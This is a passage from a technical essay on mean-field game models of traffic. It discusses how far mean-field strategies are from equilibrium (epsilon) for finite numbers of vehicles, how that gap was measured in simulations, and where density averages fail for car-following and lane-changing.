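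They prove a similar result for games without a fixed end, in which each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If the population's movement never amplifies differences, epsilon is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$. Without that condition, epsilon in some games shrinks no faster than $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. Halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many agents if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and about $6 \times 10^{20}$ times as many if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

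### When epsilon is far below the bound

Epsilon can be small even when its upper bound is vacuous, because the bound has to cover every game with the same constants, and a particular game may have structure that the general proof does not use.

The first version of the ring road is a clear case. If its cars start at independent random positions, they remain independent, as in the simple proof from the previous section, so errors don't build up from one step to the next. The expected error over all 20 cells is at most $\sqrt{19/N}$, and putting this into that proof gives

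$$\varepsilon \le \frac{43.6}{\sqrt N} + \frac{10}{N}.$$

This falls below 10 at 21 cars, compared with 42,800 for the general bound, and below 0.5 at about 7,640, compared with 17 million.

Epsilon can even be zero for any number of cars. Suppose the cars start at random with every cell equally likely, and all drive at the same speed. Every cell then has the same expected cost at each step, so a car that can't observe the others can't lower its expected cost by deviating, as in the lane game.

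Cabannes and colleagues analyse a route choice in which epsilon is small but not zero. Two roads connect the same two places. One always takes $T/2$, and the other takes $T$ multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. At the mean-field equilibrium, each driver chooses a road by tossing a coin. This is the linear shortcut from the previous section with different numbers, and a driver who always takes the first road saves $T/(4N)$. With 20 drivers, the saving is $0.0125T$. If we write the choice as a game with three states and two steps, the general bound is $3.8T$, which is about 300 times the saving and nearly four times the longest possible journey.

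Cabannes and colleagues' own formula gives about $0.044T$ for 20 drivers, because it lets a driver react to what the others actually chose. They describe the mean-field strategy as almost a Nash equilibrium with more than 20 vehicles on this network, and with more than 30 on a slightly larger one.

Epsilon can also shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$. Minyi Huang and Yang (2021), in *Linear quadratic mean field games*, prove that it is of order $1/N$ when costs are quadratic and motion is linear. Earlier proofs typically used a general inequality that gives only $1/\sqrt N$. Huang and Yang instead derive and compare explicit formulas for a player's cost under the mean-field strategy and under its best response. A quadratic cost can represent a preferred speed or a wish to match the average speed, but not a penalty that rises steeply as two cars get very close.

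Research on populations without strategic choices also suggests that mean-field approximations can be useful for small numbers. *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (2018) adds a correction for population size, which greatly improved accuracy in several examples with only 10 to 20 objects. *Mean Field and Refined Mean Field Approximations for Heterogeneous Systems* (2021) extends the correction to objects that differ from one another and proves that it reduces the error from order $1/n$ to order $1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of objects. The 2018 paper reports that the correction has limitations when the population can settle into more than one long-run pattern. This can happen in the left-and-right game, where a tiny initial imbalance decides which side everyone ends up on. These corrections improve predictions of how a population behaves,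 but they don't bound what one member could gain by deviating.

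## Measuring epsilon in a simulated driving game

For a few dozen vehicles, simulation is a more direct way to find epsilon than proving a bound. One can let a simulated vehicle deviate in the best way it can and record how much it saves. This gives the exploitability for one particular game, so it doesn't depend on the worst-case constants that make the general bounds so large.

Huang and colleagues tested their highway model this way because no theorem covered their non-separable cost. For separable costs, they cite a proof that, for any given epsilon, some number of cars and some window width are good enough, but the result as they state it gives neither value.

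### The procedure

Their procedure has six steps:

1. Smooth the cars' starting positions into a density, and solve the mean-field game from that density. The solution is a speed field $u^*(x,t)$.
2. Let each car follow the field from its own starting position. This gives the car a speed plan $\hat v_i$ and a cost $J_i$.
3. Choose one car, keep the other cars' plans fixed, and compute the chosen car's best response.
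4. Subtract the cost of the best response from the cost of the plan. The difference is the car's saving, $e_i$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every car.
6. Report the largest saving and the mean saving, each relative to cost.

For the last step, Huang and colleagues use

$$\text{MaxRA} = \frac{\max_i e_i}{\max_i |J_i|}, \qquad \text{MeanRA} = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i |J_i|}.$$

RA stands for "relative accuracy", although a smaller number means a better approximation.

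The procedure doesn't require an exact equilibrium of the N-car game, and Huang and colleagues do not know whether one exists. If none exists, a small epsilon still shows that no car can gain much by changing its plan. If exactly one exists, the plans are a good first guess for computing it. If several exist, Huang and colleagues consider the meaning of the measured error debatable.

Step 3 is easier than it looks. The other cars follow fixed plans, so the computer knows where they will be at every moment, whatever the chosen car does. The chosen car also contributes to the density at its own position, but always by the same amount, because its distance from itself is always zero. If $r_i(x,t)$ is the smoothed density of the other cars and $c$ is the car's own constant contribution, then its cost, with no preference about where it ends up, is

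$$J_i(v_i) = \int_0^T f\big(v_i(t),\; c + r_i(x_i(t),t)\big)\,dt.$$

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation solves this problem of one car driving through known traffic. On a grid of 120 cells and 480 time steps, with 20 possible speeds, the solution takes about 1.2 million evaluations per car, or 116 million for 101 cars, which is a small job for a computer.

The same steps work for any set of driving strategies. The measured epsilon includes any error in the numerical solution of the mean-field game, because the procedure tests the plans as the solver produced them. If that error is large, the measured epsilon will eventually stop falling as more cars are added.

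### Cars on a ring road

Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with 21, 41, 61, 81 and 101 cars on a ring road. The road's length, L, equalled the number of cars, N, so the average spacing between cars stayed the same. The cars started in a cluster, with a density of 80 per cent of the jam density at its centre and 20 per cent far from it. The half-width of the smoothing window, $\sigma$, was 0.05L, and the planning horizon was one time unit. They tested both the separable and the non-separable cost.

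The paper compares each car's planned cost with the cost of its best response in a game with 21 cars, and concludes that the plans are a good approximate equilibrium for both cost functions. The maximum and mean relative savings a car could get from switching to its best response both fell as the number of cars increased. The paper plots these results but does not fit a rate to the decrease.

The design of the test probably accounts for part of this trend. The window always covers a tenth of the road, so it contains about two cars when N is 21 and about ten when N is 101. Each car therefore has less influence on the density around it as N grows, so the larger games differ from the smaller ones in more than their number of players.

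If the cars are evenly spaced and the smoothing bump is triangular, a car's own contribution makes up 91 per cent of the density at its position with 21 cars, and 20 per cent with 101. Evenly spaced cars therefore hardly interact in the smallest game, so a small saving there is little evidence of how well an average represents neighbours that do affect a car.

On a real road, the stretch of traffic that affects a driver does not get longer when the road does. A simulation could test this case by keeping the window at a fixed length, such as two car spacings on each side, while adding cars and road. One car's influence on its neighbours' density would then stay the same, and the earlier proof would no longer show that the savings shrink towards zero.

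The short planning horizon could also make the measured savings much smaller. It was one time unit, compared with three in Huang and colleagues' other simulations, and the earlier bound for these costs, $2dT$, is proportional to the horizon $T$.

### Cars and trucks

Machtalay and colleagues used the longer horizon of three time units and added trucks, which were twice as long as the cars and had half their free-flow speed. They tried three layouts on a ring road:

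| Layout | Vehicles per group | Total vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| One group of cars ahead of one group of trucks | 20 to 100 | 40 to 200 |
| One group of trucks ahead of one group of cars | 20 to 100 | 40 to 200 |
| Three groups of each, alternating | 20 to 100 | 120 to 600 |

The costs were two-class versions of the separable and non-separable costs. In both, the density term averages car density and truck density, each divided by the jam density for that class.

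Machtalay and colleagues solved the mean-field game for a fixed starting density and then drew the vehicles' positions at random from it. Huang and colleagues' procedure instead computes the density from the positions. Random positions never match a density exactly, and the mismatch can add to the savings that Machtalay and colleagues measured.

To find a best response, they started from the vehicle's mean-field plan and improved it by gradient descent. The program simulates the trip, then works backward from the end, calculating at each moment how the cost of the rest of the trip would change if the vehicle were slightly further ahead. It adds the direct effect of speed on the running cost, which shows whether driving faster or slower at that moment would lower the total cost. It then adjusts the whole speed plan by a small step in that direction and repeats the process until the plan stops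 changing.

The planned costs were close to the best-response costs in all three layouts. Plans with similar costs can still involve very different driving, so comparing their speeds is also useful. The largest difference in speed between the two plans was small, and it shrank as the number of vehicles grew.

Both relative savings fell as vehicles were added, roughly as a power of N. Machtalay and colleagues fitted the exponents for each layout and found that the savings fell faster than $N^{-1/4}$, the rate they expected from general theory, though they describe the difference as slight. They found the same with cars alone.

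A faster decrease doesn't conflict with the theory, which gives only an upper bound. But the size of the exponent makes a large difference to anyone hoping to reduce epsilon by having more vehicles:

| Exponent | Saving with 200 vehicles, as a share of the saving with 40 |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 67% |
| 1/2 | 45% |
| 1 | 20% |

The fits use only five group sizes. The smoothing window again grew in proportion to the number of vehicles, so the exponents do not predict what would happen with a window of fixed length.

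### Drivers choosing roads

Cabannes and colleagues made similar measurements for drivers who choose their route through a network but not their speed or lane. Each road's travel time depends on the share of drivers on it. The study reports the mean saving over all drivers.

Their smallest network is the two-road choice from the previous section. In their version, one road always takes two time units and the other takes $1 + 2x$, where $x$ is the share of drivers on it. They estimated one driver's average travel time on each possible route by simulating the other drivers. By the same hand calculation as before, a driver who always takes the first road saves $1/(2N)$, which is 0.025 time units with 20 drivers, or about 1.2 per cent of the trip.

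Cabannes and colleagues next used the Braess network, which has five roads that form three routes, each taking 3.75 time units at the mean-field equilibrium. They judged about 30 vehicles to be enough on this network, where a mean saving of 0.05 time units is only 1.3 per cent of the trip.

The Sioux Falls network, with 7,000 vehicles travelling in each direction between two junctions, was too large for this measurement. Cabannes and colleagues could calculate a saving only in the mean-field game itself:

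| Network | Game in which they measured the saving | Mean saving | Trip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads | N drivers | 0.025 with 20 drivers (by hand) | About 2 |
| Braess | N drivers | About 0.05 | 3.75 |
| Sioux Falls | Mean-field only | 1.55 | 27.5 |

The Sioux Falls figure is only the solver's error. It doesn't include the effect of having a finite number of vehicles, which the other two figures measure.

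The Sioux Falls simulation showed another sign that the solver had not finished. Some vehicles had arrived by time 26.5 while others that had left the same place at the same time were still on the road. At a mean-field equilibrium, all vehicles with the same origin, destination and departure time must have the same travel time, because otherwise the slower ones would switch routes. Comparing travel times is quick because it doesn't require computing a best response.

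Measuring epsilon directly is most practical for small numbers of vehicles, where the theoretical bounds are least useful. But the smallest driving test by Huang and colleagues had 21 cars, and the smallest mixed test by Machtalay and colleagues had 40 vehicles, so neither shows what happens when five vehicles meet at a junction.

### When the search misses the best response

An incomplete search may miss the largest saving, so the largest one it finds gives only a lower bound on epsilon, not the upper bound that a guarantee requires.

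Gradient descent is particularly likely to miss large changes of plan. Suppose a car's mean-field plan keeps it behind a dense group of cars, at a cost of 10. Driving a little faster would put it inside the group, at a cost of 12, and driving much faster would take it past the group, at a cost of 8. The model allows this even on a single lane because it treats cars as points. A search that starts from the plan and makes only small changes that lower the cost would find no saving, although the car could save at least 2.

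The method of Machtalay and colleagues is a search of this kind, so their savings may be too low. They also use the absolute value of each saving in their ratios, which would hide a failed search. A true best response can't cost more than the plan, so a negative saving would mean that the search had failed. The savings could also be too high, because the published steps of the search do not keep speeds between zero and the maximum. A program that followed them literally could find savings at speeds that no vehicle is allowed to drive.

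*Approximate exploitability* (2020) deals with the same difficulty in large games. It notes that exact best responses are intractable in such games, and that poker researchers have used a local best response to get a lower bound on exploitability. Its own method trains a reinforcement learning agent to find a best response, and the amount of training the agent needs further indicates how hard a strategy is to exploit.

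In the ring-road game, the grid calculation described earlier avoids the problem because it compares all the available speeds in every cell. It has some rounding error, which a finer grid reduces.

A search is also more useful if its error has a known limit. If the cost it finds is at most $\eta$ above the lowest possible cost, the true saving is at most $\eta$ more than the measured one. *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this idea to vehicles that take turns updating their plans with a method that may miss the exact best response. The paper proves that if every update is within a fixed error of the best response, the vehicles approach a set of plans where none can save more than that error by changing only its own plan. The proof requires a potential function that tracks every vehicle's change in cost and cannot decrease forever.

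Random simulations can instead make epsilon look too large. Suppose ten alternative routes all take exactly as long as the planned one, and a simulation estimates each travel time with a standard error of 0.1. The route that looks fastest will appear to save about 0.15 on average. To avoid this bias, one can choose the fastest-looking route with one set of simulations and measure its saving with a new set.

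### Averages and ratios

A small mean saving can hide a large individual saving. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) treats a limit on average exploitability as a weaker condition than an epsilon-equilibrium. This caveat applies to the routing results, which are all means.

A less obvious flaw of the maximum relative saving is that it can divide one vehicle's saving by another vehicle's cost. In the driving games, that cost may even belong to the vehicle with the easiest trip, because costs are often negative and the easiest trip can have the largest cost in absolute value. In the simulations by Machtalay and colleagues, the optimal costs for the separable and non-separable functions ranged from −1.5 to 0. A vehicle on a clear road has a cost near −1.5, and a vehicle stuck in traffic has a cost near zero.

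Suppose that, of 100 cars, one has a clear road and a cost of −1.4, 98 have a cost of −0.8, and one is stuck with a cost of −0.1. The stuck car could lower its cost by 0.06 by driving differently, and no other car could lower its cost at all. The stuck car's saving is 60 per cent of its own cost, but MaxRA is 4.3 per cent and MeanRA is less than 0.1 per cent. Listing each car's saving beside its own cost would show how much the stuck car could gain.

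Ratios also make it hard to compare cost functions. In the test by Huang and colleagues, the average density was about 43 per cent of the jam density. In evenly spread traffic at that density, a car driving at its optimal speed has a running cost of about −0.07 with the separable cost and −0.16 with the non-separable one. The same absolute saving therefore gives a ratio more than twice as large with the separable cost.

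Each measurement applies to one set of starting positions. When those positions are random, the largest saving, as Djete and Touzi define it, is random too. Repeating the test with many sets of positions would show how large it gets in unlucky cases, such as when several cars start close together.

### Collisions

Neither driving study penalises collisions, so the simulated deviator can drive through the car in front. Some of its gain may therefore come from manoeuvres that are impossible on a real road, which would make the measured epsilon too high for real cars. The measured epsilon could also be too low, because near misses aren't penalised either, so a deviator gains nothing by avoiding them.

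In a simulation, it takes almost no extra effort to run the separate safety check suggested earlier, on the smallest gap between any two vehicles. Machtalay and colleagues suggest going further by including a speed-dependent safety distance in the cost. Each vehicle's cost would then depend on its distance from the vehicle ahead, which the density alone does not determine.

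## Where an average density falls short in car-following

The distance to the vehicle ahead is one of three quantities that set a following driver's acceleration in standard models. The others are the driver's own speed and the speed of the vehicle ahead. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, fitted such a model to recorded driving by people and by cars with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed automatically to keep its distance from the vehicle in front:

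$$\dot v = \frac{w(s) - v}{\tau} + k\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v), \qquad w(s) = \frac{s - s_0}{h}.$$

Here $s$ is the gap, $v$ is the driver's speed and $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The desired speed $w$ is zero at the minimum gap $s_0$ and rises with the gap at a rate set by the time gap $h$. The model keeps the desired speed between zero and the free-flow speed. The driver takes a time $\tau$ to adjust to the desired speed, and $k$ measures how strongly the driver reacts to a difference in speed.

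Suppose the cars in a single lane are 5 metres long and 25 metres apart from centre to centre, which leaves gaps of 20 metres. If $s_0$ is 2 metres and $h$ is 1.2 seconds, the desired speed is 15 metres per second. Suppose every car is travelling at that speed when one suddenly slows to 10 metres per second. With $k$ equal to 1 per second, the bottom of the range of 1 to 3 that Zhao and Yu found for human drivers, the driver behind brakes at 5 metres per second squared. This calculation uses only one other vehicle, however many are on the road.

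### The same braking in a density model

Suppose the driver behind chooses a speed from the smoothed density instead, using the non-separable cost of Huang and colleagues without looking ahead. The free-flow speed is 30 metres per second, the jam density is 150 cars per kilometre, and the smoothing bump is a triangle that reaches 50 metres each way. The smoothed density at the driver's car is 40 cars per kilometre. The car itself contributes half of this, and the cars directly ahead and behind contribute a quarter each.

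| Event (distances between car centres) | Change in density, cars per km | Change in preferred speed |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead slows to 10 m/s, still 25 m away | 0 | 0 |
| The car ahead is 20 m away | +2 | −0.4 m/s |
| The car ahead is 5 m away, so the bumpers touch | +8 | −1.6 m/s |
| The car behind is 20 m away | +2 | −0.4 m/s |

In the first row, no car has moved yet, so the density, which depends only on positions, has not changed. The driver in the car-following model starts to brake hard at this moment. By the time the bumpers touch, the density-based driver's desired speed has fallen by only 1.6 metres per second. Looking ahead would help if the driver expected the car in front to brake, but in a mean-field game each driver anticipates a smooth density, in which no individual car brakes unexpectedly.

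In the last row, symmetric influence makes the density-based driver slow down for a tailgating car, while the car-following equation has no term for the car behind. Huang and colleagues' argument that cars behind have no influence does not hold for a window this wide. A window covering only the road ahead would remove the error, but it would contain about half as many cars.

### Gaps and vehicle lengths

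Traffic with the same density can have very different gaps between cars. Suppose the cars drive in close pairs, with centres alternately 8 and 42 metres apart. There are still 40 cars per kilometre, but the gaps are now 3 and 37 metres. In the car-following model, half the drivers want to drive at less than 1 metre per second and the other half at about 29.

Car-following models also give each vehicle a length, whereas in the highway game length matters only through the jam density. If the front bumpers of successive vehicles are 25 metres apart, a vehicle behind a 5-metre car has a gap of 20 metres and a desired speed of 15 metres per second, as before. Behind a 16-metre truck, the gap is 9 metres and the desired speed is about 6 metres per second. Separate densities for cars and trucks, as in the model of Machtalay and colleagues, would show that trucks are nearby, but not whether one is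 directly in front.

### How many cars are in the window

The mean-field guarantee relies on each car having only a small effect on the density that another car responds to. If that density is an average over a window of half-width $\sigma$ on a road of length $L$, the relevant number is the average number of cars in the window,

$$n = \frac{2\sigma N}{L}.$$

| Road | Total cars | Window | Cars in the window |
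|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest test by Huang and colleagues | 21 | A tenth of the road | About 2 |
| Largest test by Huang and colleagues | 101 | A tenth of the road | About 10 |
| 2.5 km, with 25 m between cars | 100 | 100 m | 4 |
| 250 km, with 25 m between cars | 10,000 | 100 m | 4 |

In the last two rows, one car accounts for a quarter of the average density in the window, however long the road is. The total N is therefore the wrong number to use in a bound such as $c/\sqrt N$ when costs depend on nearby traffic. No theorem cited here states this, but it follows from how the proofs work. With 10,000 cars on the road and n = 4 in the window, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.01, whereas $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.5.

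A bound that uses $N$ can still be correct, but its constant has to grow. If a road is 100 times as long and has 100 times as many cars, each car's share of the traffic falls to a hundredth of what it was, but its effect on its neighbours is unchanged. The cost is therefore 100 times as sensitive to the shares. Since $\sqrt N$ grows only tenfold, the bound gets worse as the road gets longer.

In the bound $2dT$ from the highway game, $d$ is the largest error in the density, as a fraction of the jam density. An error of one car in a 100-metre window is a density error of 10 cars per kilometre, or 0.067 of the jam density, which gives a bound of 0.13 per unit of time. In steady traffic at 40 cars per kilometre, with the non-separable cost, this is about half the difference in cost between following the plan and standing still.

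Epsilon may be much smaller than this. For example, if the cars are evenly spaced and all drive at the speed that suits the density, one car may have little to gain by deviating. But a designer would have to show this by measuring epsilon with the window the cars will actually use.

### Weak and strong local interaction

Hu and colleagues use one parameter, $\beta$, between zero and one, to describe the whole range from a distant crowd to immediate neighbours. Each vehicle's cost includes a penalty for being close to each of the other vehicles. The penalty has weight $N^{\beta-1}$ and a range of order $N^{-\beta/d}$, where $d$ is now the number of dimensions in which vehicles move.

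If $\beta$ is zero, the weight is 1/N and the range is fixed. Each vehicle interacts slightly with all the others, which is the weak interaction that mean-field theory assumes. If $\beta$ is one, the weight is one and the range shrinks as fast as the spacing between vehicles as more of them share a fixed space. Each vehicle then interacts with only a few neighbours, but their effect on it doesn't fade as N grows. The 100-metre window on a lengthening road is an example of this strong local interaction, since its share of the road shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

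Flandoli, Ghio and Livieri (2021), in *N-player games and mean field games of moderate interactions*, use the same scaling for games such as crowd evacuation, where a person interacts only with the people nearby. They call the cases between zero and one "moderate" interaction. The number of neighbours within range is then of order $N^{1-\beta}$. Ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Total N | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1/4$ | $\beta = 1/2$ | $\beta = 1$ |
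|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Flandoli and colleagues prove that, for $\beta$ between zero and one half, mean-field strategies are approximate equilibria of the finite game, with an error that goes to zero as the number of players grows. Each player's neighbours become a vanishing share of the population, but their number keeps increasing.

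The later paper *Non-exchangeable mean field games with moderate interactions and common noise* (Djete, 2026) allows narrower windows. It requires only that the window shrinks and that the number of players times the window's volume goes to infinity. $\beta$ can therefore take any value strictly between zero and one, but the result still excludes $\beta = 1$, where the number of neighbours stops growing.

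Proving the converse, that exact equilibria of the finite game approach the mean-field solution, can require much stricter conditions. Cardaliaguet (2016), in *The convergence problem in mean field games with local coupling*, proves it for a window that shrinks very slowly. In one dimension, the window's width can fall as $(\ln N)^{-b}$ with $b$ below 1/102, so going from three players to a million narrows it by less than 3 per cent. The error bound also falls only as a power of $\ln N$. Djete proves convergence under the weaker condition for approximate equilibria, but without a rate.

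All three proofs assume that random noise acts directly on every player's position. Huang and colleagues' highway game has no noise, and the noise in Hu and colleagues' acceleration model acts on speed, so the theorems don't apply to either model as it stands. They still support the inference about $n$, because each requires the number of neighbours to grow without limit, and a following driver has one vehicle in front.

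### Ten vehicles on a line

Hu and colleagues simulated the two extremes with ten vehicles that all start at position −1 and aim for position 1. A vehicle pays 0.1 times the square of its control, which is its speed in one version and its acceleration in the other. At the end it pays 10 times the square of its distance from the target. Along the way, its penalty for a neighbour at distance $z$ is

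$$\frac{N^{\beta-1}}{1 + (N^{\beta}z)^2}.$$

The strategies come from minimising an alpha-potential function, a single function that approximately tracks each vehicle's cost, not from solving a mean-field game.

With $\beta$ equal to zero, the vehicles followed nearly identical paths in both versions. With $\beta$ equal to one, they chose different controls to give one another space, and their paths separated. The penalties explain why:

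| Ten vehicles | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest penalty from one neighbour, per unit of time | 0.1 | 1 |
| Distance at which the penalty halves | 1 | 0.1 |
| Penalty when all ten are at the same position | 0.9 | 9 |
| Saving from staying 0.1 away from the other nine | 0.009 | 4.5 |

A mean-field solution usually gives every vehicle the same speed plan. If all ten vehicles followed that plan, they would always occupy the same position. With weak interaction, a vehicle that kept 0.1 away from the rest would reduce its penalty by only 1 per cent, so the shared plan could be close to an equilibrium. With strong interaction, keeping the same distance would halve its penalty, before counting the effort of moving, so the mean-field solution would do badly.

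The roughly 500-fold difference between the two settings in the last row combines a factor of ten from the larger weight with a factor of about 50 from the shorter range. Starting every vehicle at the same point also makes the difference larger than it would be on a road, where cars start some distance apart.

Hu and colleagues conclude that strong interaction is more effective for avoiding collisions, but the comparison shows only that the paths spread out. The penalty is at most 1 per neighbour, so a vehicle might accept a collision if avoiding it took enough effort.

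### Inertia and limits on acceleration

In the version of the strong-interaction test where vehicles controlled their speed, they often made detours and even moved backwards briefly to avoid others, yet they still reached the target accurately. In the version where they controlled their acceleration, their paths were smoother but their final positions were scattered. Hu and colleagues attribute this to inertia, which raises the penalty for sharp turns and last-minute corrections. Stopping 0.2 from the target adds a penalty of 0.4, which is less than the penalty for sharing a position with one neighbour for half a unit of time.

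The acceleration version included a small random disturbance, but the paths stayed close together under the same disturbance when interaction was weak, so inertia is more likely the cause of the scatter. But some of the separation under speed control came from reversing, which a car on a motorway can't do.

Inertia matters even more in car-following. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second and both can brake equally hard, but the driver behind starts braking one second later. The gap shrinks by 30 metres by the time both have stopped. In a model where drivers control their speed directly, the second car can match the first car's speed at every moment, and the gap doesn't shrink. A plan from such a model may therefore include gaps too short for real cars.

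This matters more when traffic changes abruptly. In the simplified form of the non-separable game, a car's deceleration equals the free-flow speed multiplied by the rate at which $\rho/\rho_{\text{jam}}$ rises at the car's location. If the density there rises by half the jam density over ten seconds, a car with a free-flow speed of 30 metres per second brakes at a comfortable 1.5 metres per second squared. If the same rise takes one second, the car would have to brake at 15 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can manage.

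*Optimization of Trajectories in Bounded-Acceleration Traffic Models Using Mean Field Game Framework* (2025) addresses this problem by combining a mean-field game with a traffic model that limits acceleration. The limit rules out impossible changes of speed, but it does not by itself determine the distance between a car and the vehicle in front.

Including acceleration can also reduce the effective number of neighbours, if a cost depends on how many cars are close in both position and speed. If 1,000 cars are spread evenly over the possible positions and speeds, a window covering a tenth of the positions contains 100 of them, but only ten if it is also limited to a tenth of the speeds.

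### Human drivers and automated cars together

The highway game assumes that every car is automated and minimises the same cost function. An early extension, *Stabilizing Traffic via Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Di and colleagues, 2019), added human drivers. It kept the mean-field game for the automated cars and used the Aw-Rascle-Zhang model for the human drivers, who gradually adjust their speed towards one that suits the total density. In this model, a small disturbance in steady human traffic can grow into a stop-and-go wave.

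The simulation used a ring road 1 kilometre long and started with a 10 per cent wave in the density. Traffic counted as unstable if this disturbance at least doubled within the planning horizon of about 67 seconds, the time a car needs to go round twice at full speed. At 40 per cent of the jam density, traffic with only human drivers was unstable, and automating 30 per cent of the cars stabilised it. Denser traffic needed a larger automated share. When all the cars are automated, small disturbances stay bounded at every density, according to a linear analysis with a computer-assisted proof.

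This study was about waves, not individual incentives, so it did not measure epsilon. Its jam density is one car per 7.5 metres, so at 40 per cent of that density the ring would hold about 53 cars, 16 of them automated. The model represents the cars as two smooth densities, so it can't show whether the positions of the 16 automated cars matter, or whether one of them could gain by driving differently.

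The theoretical bounds are also loose for unstable traffic, because their constants grow exponentially with the horizon when disturbances can grow. A disturbance that kept doubling every 67 seconds would be about 500 times as large after ten minutes. Huang and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which one automated car stabilised a ring of about twenty vehicles. The mean-field approximation assumes that no single vehicle can have such a large effect on the others.

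Dividing cars into human-driven and automated classes may not capture the differences that matter. Zhao and Yu found clear differences between the class averages. For example, most human drivers had a minimum gap below 5 metres, while some automated cars had one of 15 to 20 metres. But two drivers of the same class could differ more than the two class averages did. In data from 40 people driving on an 800-metre ring, one group of ten was faster than the others at almost every density. Even within that group, speeds ranged from 45 to 55 kilometres per hour at about 40 vehicles per kilometre.

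In the earlier example, with a gap of 20 metres and a time gap of 1.2 seconds, raising the minimum gap from 2 to 15 metres lowers the desired speed from 15 metres per second to about 4. Adding vehicle classes would account for some of these differences, but each class needs its own density. If two of the four cars in a 100-metre window are automated, each density is an average over two cars.

Zhao and Yu instead give each vehicle a continuous attribute, based on its driver's preferred speed and how erratically they drive. The attribute travels with the vehicle, and the speed of traffic at any point depends on the density and the average attribute there. The model does not need to divide vehicles into classes, but it still describes the surrounding traffic by an average.

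### Traffic waves over kilometres

The objections so far concern a car's response to its immediate neighbours. For someone who wants to know how a jam will spread over several kilometres, density is the quantity of interest, and the windows can be much longer. With an average spacing of 25 metres:

| Window | Cars in the window | One car's share of the density | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
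| 100 m | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 km | 40 | 2.5% | 16% |
| 10 km | 400 | 0.25% | 5% |

The last column assumes that cars are at independent random positions. Real cars keep some distance from one another, so the variation is probably smaller.

The continuity equation is exact for a stretch of road without ramps, regardless of what drivers respond to. A model can therefore get the gaps between individual cars wrong and still predict the length of a queue fairly well if its average speeds are about right.

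Those average speeds remain a source of error. When Zhao and Yu used the Aw-Rascle-Zhang model to reproduce waves in recorded traffic, the errors were about 31 per cent for density, 30 per cent for speed and 15 per cent for flow. Adding the driver attribute reduced them to about 26, 24 and 14 per cent. Neither model is a mean-field game, but both describe traffic by density, as a mean-field game does, so a mean-field game would not automatically be more accurate.

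Zhao and Yu also object that mean-field games assume drivers know the positions and speeds of all other vehicles, when people and automated cars know only about those nearby. In the highway game, a car does need a forecast for the whole road, but only of density, which roadside sensors and connected vehicles can estimate without tracking every car. A driver two kilometres from a jam can use such an estimate to slow down early, and at that distance the positions of individual cars matter little.

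A mean-field game is therefore better suited to choosing a car's speed over the next few minutes than its braking over the next few seconds. A car could use the mean-field speed as a target and let a separate car-following controller manage the gap to the car ahead. The epsilon guarantee would not apply to this combination, because the cars would no longer be using the strategies it covers. Someone would have to measure epsilon again with the controller included.

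## Where an average density falls short in lane-changing

A car changing lanes must find a gap between two particular cars in another lane, move into it, and rely on the driver behind to leave room, whereas a car-following controller manages a gap that the car already has. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes lane-changing as judging whether the other lane would be better in the long run while predicting how nearby drivers will respond.

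### What a lane change adds

Suppose a car 5 metres long moves into the middle of a 37-metre gap, leaving 16 metres in front of it and 16 metres behind. In the car-following model from the previous section, the desired speed of the driver behind falls from about 29 metres per second to about 12. This drop does not depend on N, the number of cars on the road. In a mean-field game, the same lane change moves only 1/N of the traffic from one lane to another, and that share approaches zero as N grows.

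Lane changes also let cars overtake, which the highway game of Huang and colleagues rules out. A model of overtaking must allow at least two speeds at the same point along the road, one for each lane or each kind of driver.

Density also does not determine whether there is a gap to move into. Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, assumes that drivers want a gap of at least 30 metres for an ordinary lane change. An aggressive driver may enter a gap of 10 to 30 metres and force the car behind to brake, a manoeuvre known as a cut-in. Suppose three lanes each have 40 cars per kilometre. The cars are 5 metres long, so the average gap is 20 metres in every lane:

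| Spacing of the cars | Gaps | Share over 30 m | Share from 10 to 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | All 20 m | 0% | 100% |
| Close pairs | Alternately 3 m and 37 m | 50% | 0% |
| Random | Exponentially distributed | 22% | 38% |

A driver beside the evenly spaced lane would find no room for an ordinary lane change anywhere along it, while a driver beside the lane of pairs would find room behind every second car. In the random lane, which uses the distribution Song assumes, a driver who can reach four gaps has a 36 per cent chance that none is over 30 metres.

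### One density per lane

Festa and Göttlich (2018), in *A Mean Field Games approach for multi-lane traffic management*, give each lane its own density and continuity equation. Cars that leave one lane appear in another, so the total number of cars stays the same. Each car has a running cost of $1/(\rho_{\max} - \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the density in its lane and $\rho_{\max}$ is the jam density, so the cost rises steeply as traffic approaches a standstill. Changing lanes adds a cost of $\kappa$ for each lane the car moves across.

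The value function $V(x,\alpha,t)$ is now the lowest cost for the rest of the trip from position $x$ in lane $\alpha$. Because a car can always switch, this cost can never exceed the cost of switching and continuing from another lane:

$$V(x,\alpha,t) \le \min_{\beta \ne \alpha}\big\{V(x,\beta,t) + \kappa|\alpha-\beta|\big\}.$$

Where the left-hand side is smaller, the car should stay in its lane, and the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation applies as before. Where the two sides are equal, the car can switch at no loss. This either-or condition is a variational inequality. Suppose the rest of a trip would cost 10 if the car stayed in the right lane and 8.5 if it were already in the left lane, and $\kappa$ is 1. A car in the right lane should switch, which lowers its cost to 9.5. $\kappa$ must be positive, or a car could switch back and forth endlessly at no cost.

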